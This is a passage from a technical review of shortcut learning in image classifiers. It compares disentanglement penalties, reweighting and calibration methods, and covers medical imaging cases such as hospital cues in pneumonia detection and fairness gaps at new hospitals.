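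#### A beaten adversary is not proof

An adversary can fail to detect the shortcut because the encoder has removed it or because the encoder has hidden it from that particular adversary. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found the second case in text classifiers. The adversary seemed to fail completely during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards still recovered substantial information about attributes such as the writer's race. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) therefore recommends freezing the finished representation and continuing to train the adversary on it. There is evidence that the information has gone only if the adversary still fails.

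The adversarial objective can also conflict with the task. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. An adversary can then guess the background with 95% accuracy from any representation that identifies the bird perfectly. Reducing the adversary to chance on these pictures means losing information about the bird. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on this trade-off between task accuracy and hiding an attribute.

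### Splitting the representation in two

Instead of erasing the shortcut, a network can give it a place of its own. In Müller and Berens's version, the encoder produces two short vectors. One linear classifier predicts the label y₁ from z₁, and another predicts the shortcut y₂ from z₂. A penalty D discourages statistical dependence between the two vectors:

$$\min\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\text{CE}(z_1 \to y_1) + \text{CE}(z_2 \to y_2)\Big] + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2)$$

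Without the penalty, z₁ could store the shortcut as well. The method needs shortcut labels for training, but the finished model predicts the task label from z₁ alone. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) compared several choices of D on digits and chest X-rays, and the 2026 study by Müller and Berens tests three.

#### Distance correlation

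Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. *Distance correlation* instead asks whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. For a batch of N images, compute the distance between every pair of z₁ vectors. Centre the resulting table by subtracting the mean of each row and each column and adding back the overall mean. Call the result A, and let B be the same for z₂. Then

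$$\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}, \qquad D_{\text{dCor}} = \frac{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2)}{\sqrt{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_1)\,\text{dCov}(z_2,z_2)}}$$

With unlimited data, the distance correlation between two vectors is zero only if they are independent. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its ordinary correlation with its own square is 0, but the distance correlation is about 0.56.

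#### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. It is also zero only under independence, but it is hard to calculate for a network's features. The *mutual information neural estimator* (MINE) trains a small network T to score pairs of vectors:

$$D_{\text{MI}} = \sup_{T}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}\big[T(z_1,z_2)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{T(z_1,z_2)}\big]\Big\}$$

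The two vectors come from the same image in a real pair and from different images in a shuffled pair. If T can score real pairs higher, the vectors are dependent.

The estimator needs many extra updates because T must adapt as the encoder changes. It also gives only a lower bound on mutual information. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) notes that reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the true value falls.

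#### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how different two distributions are. It uses a kernel k, a function that is large when two vectors are close together:

$$D_{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k\big(z_1^{(i)},z_1^{(j)}\big) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k\big(z_2^{(i)},z_2^{(j)}\big) - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k\big(z_1^{(i)},z_2^{(j)}\big)$$

Müller and Berens use this formula to encourage independence, but it only compares the distribution of z₁ across images with the distribution of z₂ across images, regardless of which z₁ goes with which z₂. If the network copied z₁ into z₂, the vectors would be completely dependent, but the penalty would be about zero because the two distributions would be identical. Two independent vectors centred on different values would get a large penalty. A test of independence would have to compare real pairs with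 shuffled ones, as MINE does.

Müller and Berens's own results fit this objection. In one experiment, the task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was whether the strokes were thin or thick. Stroke thickness matched the label in 95% of the training images. After training, they predicted thickness from z₁ on a balanced test set by comparing each image with its 30 nearest neighbours. A clean separation would give about 50% accuracy.

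| Penalty | Thickness predicted from z₁, original training data | Thickness predicted from z₁, rebalanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 52% |
| MINE | 48% | 52% |
| MMD | 72% | 98% |

With MMD and rebalancing, stroke thickness was almost perfectly predictable from the part of the representation reserved for the digit. The same combination gave 96% on retinal scans. Rebalancing alone also left the shortcut in z₁, although it removed the incentive to use it.

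### Why the penalty works against accuracy

Distance correlation separated the two features much better after rebalancing. Correlated training data cause trouble for any penalty that correctly measures dependence, and a short calculation shows why.

Suppose the label and the shortcut each have two equally common values and agree in 95% of images. Before seeing anything, the uncertainty about the shortcut is 1 bit. Once the label is known, the remaining uncertainty is

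$$H(y_2 \mid y_1) = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

The label and the shortcut therefore share 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If z₁ predicts the label perfectly and z₂ predicts the shortcut perfectly, the two vectors must share at least as much, because processing a vector cannot create information that it doesn't contain:

$$I(z_1;z_2) \ \ge\ I(y_1;y_2) \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

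The minimum depends on how often the label and the shortcut agree:

| Agreement | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shared information (bits) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 |

A penalty strong enough to force independence must therefore lower accuracy. At 95% agreement, if z₁ still predicts the label perfectly and z₂ is independent of it, z₂ can predict the shortcut correctly in at most 55% of the images. That would be harmless for someone who only needs the label, but the loss weights both predictions equally, so the network could just as well lose accuracy on the label instead. Funke and colleagues proved more generally that if two attributes share any information, independent parts cannot both represent their attributes fully.

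Rebalancing the data so that the label and the shortcut agree in half the images removes the information they share, so a model can predict both perfectly and still keep the two predictions independent.

#### Penalising only the excess

MINE separated the digits from their stroke thickness even without rebalancing, which seems to contradict the calculation. But a moderate penalty doesn't force independence. It only makes dependence costly, and the cost differs between solutions. Suppose z₂ stores exactly the shortcut, and compare three possibilities for z₁ at 95% agreement:

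| What z₁ stores | Information shared with z₂ | Information shared once the label is known |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The label | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
| The label and the shortcut | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |

Removing the shortcut from z₁ saves 0.29 bits without reducing accuracy. Removing the label as well saves another 0.71 bits but raises the classification loss. With a suitable λ, a network could therefore remove the shortcut and keep the label. This may be why MINE succeeded, though the result also appears to depend on a well-chosen λ.

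The last column of the table suggests a better penalty. Funke and colleagues minimise *conditional* mutual information, the dependence that remains once one of the attributes is known. This penalty is zero when the separation is clean, so it no longer conflicts with accuracy.

One method takes the images that share an attribute value, such as all the men in a set of faces, and shuffles the parts of the representation meant for other attributes among those images. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the real combinations from the shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The method repeats this for every attribute.

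They first compared the penalties on a linear problem with an exact solution. The task was to estimate two noisy quantities that had a correlation of 0.8 in training and none in testing. The figures are the shares of variance that each model explained:

| Training objective | Correlated training data | Uncorrelated test data |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| With mutual information at zero | 69.8% | 65.0% |
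| With conditional mutual information at zero | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Forcing full independence did more harm than leaving the correlation alone. Forcing conditional independence lowered performance by one point on the training distribution and did not lower it when the correlation disappeared.

On CelebA, Funke and colleagues created a correlation of 0.8 between being male and smiling. An ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49% of non-smiling men, and their method failed to recognise 25%. The user has to specify which correlation to remove, and the shuffling works only for attributes with distinct categories. But the method doesn't need every label for every image, and it still did better than the alternatives when labels were scarce.

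### Newer methods without shortcut labels

Some newer methods try to find the shortcut in a disentangled representation without labels for it. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues still applies, so each method must assume something about what the shortcut looks like.

#### Making the classifier less sensitive

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, assume that shortcut variables correlate more strongly with the label than core variables do. Their method, SITAR, leaves the shortcut in the representation but makes the classifier less sensitive to it. It trains a classifier together with a β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger push towards independent latent variables. For each latent variable z_j, it computes the absolute correlation v_j between the variable's average value for each image and the label. It then adds noise in proportion:

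$$\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha\,v_j\,e_j, \qquad e_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The classifier f has to predict the label from the noisy variables and to give similar outputs with and without the noise. When the noise is small, the second requirement is equivalent to the penalty

$$\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right\|^2$$

The derivatives make up the classifier's *Jacobian*, so this technique is a form of Jacobian regularisation. On coloured digits, the colour variable had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, which makes the penalty on it about 52 times as strong as on a variable with a correlation of 0.1.

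Pal and colleagues claim that SITAR works even without bias-conflicting examples in the training data, and they tested this by removing all of them. The digit scores are for test images with mostly reversed colours, and the other scores are worst-group accuracies.

| Training data without conflicting examples | ERM | JTT | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| CelebA, hair colour (shortcut: gender) | 27.5% | 26.3% | 58.9% |
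| CelebA, attractiveness (shortcut: smiling) | 15.3% | 20.9% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds | 23.9% | 18.8% | 31.0% |

The claim is well supported on the digits, partly supported on the faces and barely supported on Waterbirds, where SITAR did worse than chance on the worst group. In another Waterbirds experiment, SITAR scored 87.3%, barely above JTT, using pretrained features and the standard training set, which includes conflicting examples.

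The difference probably comes from how many latent variables encode each feature. Colour takes up a single variable, while a digit's shape is spread over several, each only weakly correlated with the label. A landscape background is also spread over many variables, so no single variable stands out. Pal and colleagues also attribute the low score to the difficulty of disentangling such backgrounds.

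Two further tests on the digits show how much SITAR depends on its assumption. When the push towards independence was too weak, accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10%, the same as for ERM. Adding equal noise to every variable didn't help either. If the core feature occupied the most strongly correlated variable, SITAR would suppress it instead of the shortcut. When colour carried no information about the label, SITAR scored 69.9% and ERM 73.8%, so using SITAR unnecessarily reduces accuracy slightly.

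#### Separating concepts with a diffusion model

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a *diffusion model*, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. An encoder represents each training image as a set of separate "concepts", and the diffusion model learns to reconstruct the image from them.

To find the shortcut, Zhao and colleagues train a simple classifier on the concepts and select the images it classifies most confidently. They treat the concepts that contribute most to its decisions on those images as the shortcut. This assumes that a classifier trained on biased data relies mainly on the shortcut. If the classifier relied on the core feature instead, the method would wrongly mark that feature as the shortcut. EIIL fails in a similar way when its first network has learned the core feature.

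The selected concepts provide an estimated shortcut label for each image. A large pretrained image network then produces two representations, one for predicting the label and one for predicting the shortcut. Before each prediction, the method removes the directions that the other classifier uses:

$$\tilde h = (I - BB^{\top})\,h$$

Here h is one of the two representations, and the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the other classifier's directions. Finally, the method applies group DRO to the estimated groups. It also uses a second set of estimated groups from XRM, an earlier method.

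| Components | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% | 9.4% |
| Concept labels | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 87.2% |
| Concept labels and projection | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| Concept labels and XRM labels | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| All three | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 92.0% |

The full method had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets among the methods that Zhao and colleagues list as using no group information. Most of the improvement over ERM came from estimating the groups. Separating the two representations added 0.6 to 3.9 points when both sets of labels were available, but without the XRM labels it lowered the scores on Waterbirds and MetaShift.

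The comparison with earlier methods is also uneven. Zhao and colleagues copied most of the scores for those methods from the original papers, some of which used different pretrained networks. They chose the final version of each model by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels.

#### Robot control

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) studies shortcut learning in robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In a simulated experiment, each task was paired with a particular camera angle during training, and the pairing was changed for the test. A model that predicted future states from an entangled representation never completed the task it was given.

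Replacing the model's prediction targets with disentangled ones, which represent the task separately, raised the success rate to 44%. Also disentangling the representation of the current scene raised the rate further, to 58%. The paper's measure of reliance on the camera angle fell from 0.65 to 0.06 with the first step and barely changed with the second, so the remaining failures probably have other causes.

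## Do these methods make medical image classifiers safer?

Rebalancing and disentanglement can make a medical image classifier much more accurate for patients whose images contradict a known shortcut. It is less clear whether the improvement lasts when the classifier is used at another hospital, where many shortcuts stop working.

### Hospital cues in pneumonia detection

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study's 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of the images from the other two sources.

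They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the percentage of all possible pairs of one patient with the disease and one without it in which the model scores the patient with the disease higher, so guessing scores 50.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
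| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 93.1 | 81.5 |

The network trained on both sources scored 93.1 on the pooled test set, but it was no better within either source than a network trained on that source alone. In nearly three-quarters of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the patient without it from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 86.1.

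A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. But cropping out the marker would not remove every cue, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

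The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used a different manufacturer's scanners. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a classifier could use the type of scanner as a shortcut.

To test whether unequal disease rates cause the reliance on hospital cues, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how it was divided:

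| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9 | 64.1 |

Equalising the rates, a form of rebalancing, gave the lowest score on the pooled test and the highest on the Indiana images. A developer who looked only at the pooled test would have rejected it. However, the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

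A network with this shortcut could miss pneumonia in patients at a hospital or department where the disease is rare. Zech and colleagues also warn about chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung. A network that learns to rely on the tube could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not yet been treated.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often trained detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so the source predicted the label almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt one such detector and tested it on images from other hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). They varied the training slightly to produce hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19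 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, reported in 2021 that the models did well on images from the original collection that were not used in training, but that accuracy fell by half on the external images. Maps of the image regions that influenced the models highlighted text markers, image corners and the patient's position, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. Training on a second collection, from a single region, led to a similar drop.

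A wrong diagnosis and the wrong treatment would have harmed patients at a new hospital. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used such models in the clinic, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Reweighting cannot fix a dataset in which every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, because there are no bias-conflicting examples to reweight. Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

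### Removing a known shortcut

When some conflicting examples do exist, how well can training remove the shortcut? Müller and Berens compared rebalancing, adversarial training and methods that split the representation in two. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Tell 0–4 from 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | Patient's sex |
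| Retinal scans | Detect drusen (deposits under the retina) | An artificial filter that imitates scanner noise |

In each training set, the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of images, and both labels were about equally common. They trained every model five times, each time setting aside a different fifth of the data to choose the best version. For the medical images, no patient appeared in both parts. They then tested the models on the original test set, a balanced one, and an inverted one in which the shortcut pointed the wrong way 95% of the time. The table gives average AUROC:

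| Method | Digits, inverted | X-rays, original | X-rays, inverted | Retina, balanced | Retina, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| Adversarial training | 96 | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 96 | 85 | 72 | 97 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 |
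| Mutual information (MINE) | 98 | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 |
| MINE and rebalancing | 97 | 86 | 84 | 98 | 97 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did about as well as the best disentanglement methods. The one-point difference on the inverted set is well within the variation between runs. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the score on the inverted set from 90 to 98 and cut the standard deviation over the five runs from 9 points to less than half a point.

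The nine-point gain on the original X-ray test set mostly reverses a loss that the experiment caused, so it is weak evidence of a benefit for ordinary patients. Müller and Berens selected CheXpert training images to create a 95% link between sex and pleural effusion, which the dataset doesn't naturally have. A model trained on the unselected images might have had much less to gain.

#### The leakage test

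A model can rank patients well while its representation still contains the shortcut. To check for this, Müller and Berens used the same nearest-neighbour test as for stroke thickness, but predicted the shortcut from the disease part of the representation. Accuracy near 50% again means that the shortcut is cleanly separated from the disease part.

| Method | Patient's sex, from the disease part | Pleural effusion, from the disease part | Scanner filter, from the disease part |
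|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85% | 68% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 67% | 76% | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 69% | 74% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 76% | 71% | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 54% | 80% | 55% |
| MINE | 52% | 80% | 53% |

(For adversarial training, which doesn't split the representation, the figures refer to all of it.)

With ERM, the features meant to encode the disease predicted the patient's sex better than they predicted the disease. Rebalancing reduced this leakage, and adding distance correlation nearly eliminated it, even though rebalancing had almost the same AUROC on the X-rays with or without distance correlation.

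The leftover information about sex could matter if another hospital refits the final layer on its own patients and sex is correlated with the disease there, because the new layer can use that information. A model that no longer stores sex in its disease features would be less vulnerable to this problem. Müller and Berens did not test refitting, so this benefit is expected but has not been measured.

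Leakage is also a poor measure of how much a model currently uses the shortcut. Sex was about equally easy to predict after rebalancing (67%) and after adversarial training (69%), yet the two models' AUROC scores on inverted data were 84 and 64, respectively. The leakage test is therefore useful for choosing between models that do equally well on inverted data, but it can't replace testing on that data.

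#### Why mutual information worked without rebalancing

Distance correlation needed rebalancing but MINE did not, likely in part because the two penalties respond differently when the network drops the shortcut. The digit experiment suggested that a moderate mutual-information penalty can remove the shortcut without also removing information about the label.

An idealised calculation shows why distance correlation is less suitable for this. Suppose that the disease and the shortcut are both yes-or-no features, and that the second part of the representation stores exactly the shortcut. The table compares two possibilities for the disease part:

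| What the disease part stores | Mutual information, 95% agreement | Distance correlation, 95% agreement | Distance correlation, 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and shortcut | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Disease only | 0.71 bits | 0.90 | 0 |

When the shortcut and the disease label agree in 95% of cases, removing the shortcut from the disease part of the representation lowers mutual information by 29% but distance correlation by only about 8%, so the network gains little from separating the two cleanly. After rebalancing, the same change lowers distance correlation from 0.82 to zero, which fits the large improvement in the experiment.

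Another possible reason is that MINE trained for much longer. On the X-rays, it made 132 passes through the data and took 52 minutes, compared with 19 passes and 14 minutes for distance correlation alone. Distance correlation with rebalancing needed 2 passes and 3 minutes, so it is the more practical choice where shortcut labels allow rebalancing. On the digits, MINE took 501 minutes, compared with 3.

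#### How strong the shortcut must be

The benefits depended on how closely the shortcut and the label agreed in training. On the digits, no method clearly improved on ERM until agreement exceeded 85%. The gains were about 5 to 10 points at 95% and up to 30 at 98%. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, so the level of agreement at which correction becomes useful varies between datasets.

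The experiments were also simpler than clinical practice. The representation had only four numbers, two for the disease and two for the shortcut. With distance correlation and rebalancing, the disease part collapsed onto a line, so it effectively held a single number. There was only one shortcut, which had two values and which the researchers knew about in advance. Müller and Berens note, citing DeGrave and colleagues, that a model may switch to another shortcut after losing the first. For example, a model corrected for sex could still rely on the scanner.

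### Correcting the score instead of the representation

Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that the representation may not need to change. They studied the chest-tube shortcut in pneumothorax detection. In their training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a tube, and most patients without a pneumothorax did not. An ordinary network learns that patients with tubes usually have the disease and those without usually don't, and its scores reflect those different rates.

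Their remedy adjusts the scores as if the disease were equally common in both groups. Write r for the original score, π_g for the disease rate in group g and π* for a shared rate. The adjusted score is

$$r' = \frac{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\,r}{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\,r + \dfrac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_g}\,(1-r)}$$

Suppose the disease rate is 75% among patients with a tube and 25% among those without. An X-ray that gives no information apart from the tube would score 0.75 with a tube and 0.25 without. Assuming a rate of 50% in both groups changes both scores to 0.5. Kina and Petersen made this correction by fitting a separate curve to each group's validation images, weighted so that the disease was equally common in both groups.

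They measured AUROC separately on aligned patients (diseased with a tube, healthy without) and misaligned ones (diseased without a tube, healthy with one). On CheXpert, the results were:

| Model | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.5 | 73 | 22.6 | 73 |
| DFR | 80.6 | 72.0 | 45.2 | 59.0 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 89.3 | 75.7 | 56.8 | 87.4 |

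Before the correction, the network ranked an untreated patient with a collapsed lung below a healthy patient with a tube in about 77% of such pairs. Afterwards, it ranked both kinds of pair equally well. This supports earlier evidence that a network can learn useful features while relying on a shortcut. With MedSigLIP, a medical image model pretrained on other data, the correction seems to have gone too far, since misaligned patients then had the higher score.

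Part of the fall from 99.5 to 73 corrects an inflated score, because a classifier that detected only tubes would score 100 on the aligned patients. The fall would still mean more errors at a hospital where nearly all the patients were aligned.

Such a correction normally leaves the order of patients' scores *within* each group unchanged, so it can't make the network better at telling which patients without a tube have a collapsed lung. It raises the scores of all patients without a tube, so more untreated cases would reach a fixed alarm threshold, but so would more healthy patients.

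The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a tube, which is easier to determine than a subtle scanner effect. The evidence is also limited, since each test set had only 100 images and another network inferred the tube labels for CheXpert.

### Corrections that do not travel

Age, sex and race can also act as shortcuts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, including group DRO, resampling and adversarial training. The researchers then tested them on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

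They measured a *fairness gap*, the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error. That error was missing a disease for most tasks, and declaring an ill patient healthy for the "no finding" task. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

A test much like the leakage test also showed that the networks' features contained information about age, sex and race. Networks that stored more of this information tended to have larger fairness gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task. This doesn't prove that the information caused the gaps, since a network can store information without using it.

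The corrections worked on new patients from the same source as the training data. Ordinary networks trained to detect an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close that gap with little loss of AUROC.

But the fairest networks in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between networks' fairness gaps in Boston and at new sites for 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. In five, the correlation was negative, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three others, it was positive but below 0.5. Overall AUROC transferred much more reliably, so a hospital could confirm that a network had kept its accuracy and miss a change in its fairness.

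In one example, a network trained on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On images from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points.

#### Choosing a model for a new hospital

Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a network without data from the new hospital, using 42 combinations of external dataset, task and patient grouping. Choosing the network whose features contained the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial training transferred best. The paper reports extremely small p-values for these comparisons, but they seem to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, so they overstate the certainty.

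Adversarial training did much worse in the X-ray experiment by Müller and Berens. The strength of the correlation may explain the difference. When sex and disease agree in 95% of cases, erasing information about sex also tends to erase information about the disease. Without rebalancing, Müller and Berens's adversarial models got worse once agreement exceeded 90%. Yang and colleagues used the correlations that occur naturally in the data, so erasing the attribute probably conflicted less with predicting the disease.

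Erasing demographic information isn't always right, however. Sex directly affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model that ignored it could be less accurate for everyone. Yang and colleagues let those who deploy a model decide which demographic differences it should use.

### Effects on the better-served group

A fairness gap can close because performance drops for the better-served group rather than improving for the worse-served one. Yang and colleagues warn about this "levelling down". They also found that fairer networks for the "no finding" task had larger differences in *calibration* between groups, so the same score corresponded to different actual risks. Doctors who used one threshold for everyone could then overtreat one group and undertreat another.

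These methods sometimes help the better-served group more than the group they were meant to help. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a pneumonia detector trained on data that were 57% male gave more false alarms for women. Balanced sampling and adversarial training reduced that difference without lowering overall performance. But detection of true cases improved more in men, which widened the gap in missed cases. Whether the detector became fairer depends on whether false alarms or missed cases matter more.

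The results were better in a study of heart scans. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to outline the heart's chambers and muscle, using scans from 4,221 White people and only 15 Black people. Showing the networks equal numbers of scans from each group significantly improved the outlines for Black people without significantly worsening them for White people.

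Earlier work had traced part of the problem to regions outside the heart, so the researchers also tried cropping them out. One network located the heart in the full scan, and a second outlined it in the cropped image. Cropping improved results for both groups and narrowed the gap between them, and adding oversampling narrowed it further. Cropping removes misleading information for all groups, whereas reweighting shifts emphasis from one group to another. It works only when the shortcut lies outside the relevant part of the image, so it would not remove a scanner effect that covers the whole image.

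The researchers also tested the networks on 84 patients from a London hospital, 54 of them Black and 30 White, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. That is encouraging, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The test also used stored scans. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of such methods, treats external tests like this one as stronger evidence than internal ones, but distinguishes them from following a model in use, where the mix of patients can change and doctors may not trust its output.

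## Do the reported gains survive independent comparison?

Most of the scores cited so far come from papers that introduce a method, and a method's inventors usually choose the datasets, the settings and the methods it is compared with. Steinmann and colleagues also note that researchers seldom compare similar methods. In broader comparisons, balancing groups or classes still often helps, but the size of the gain and the ranking of the methods depend heavily on the test conditions.

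### Hiding the group labels

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built SubpopBench, which compares 20 methods on 12 image, text and medical datasets. They trained over 10,000 models. For each method on each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three random seeds.

They tested each method with group labels for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither. Without group labels, methods such as group DRO treat each class as a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in this hardest condition:

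| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 13.7% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

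Classifier retraining and DFR, which both keep the features from ordinary training and refit the final layer on balanced data, did best on average. JTT and Learning from Failure barely improved on ERM or did worse when group labels were also missing from the validation data.

DFR's gain, about six points on average, also varies widely across datasets. Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert account for roughly 90% of it, and DFR scored slightly below ERM on six of the other datasets. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set probably raise DFR's score on that dataset.

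Yang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kind of problem in each dataset. Balancing the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where spurious correlation was the main problem and by 11.9 points where class sizes were very unequal. It made no difference where some attributes were rare, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test set contained attributes absent from training.

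#### Choosing a model without group labels

Choosing models by average validation accuracy can greatly reduce accuracy on the worst group. Yang and colleagues found that choosing them by accuracy on the worst *class* works much better. On six datasets, they compared several criteria for when to stop training with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible, compared with 15.0 points for stopping at the highest overall accuracy.

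This probably works because the worst group often belongs to the class with the lowest accuracy, as blond men do in CelebA. It would not work for every shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of each class, a model that uses only the shortcut still gets a high worst-class accuracy of 95%.

#### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on group-balanced data, but they had lower worst-class *precision*. A class's precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. An invented test with 100 ill and 900 healthy patients shows how the two measures can conflict:

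| Model | Ill patients found | False alarms | Worst-class accuracy | Precision for "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
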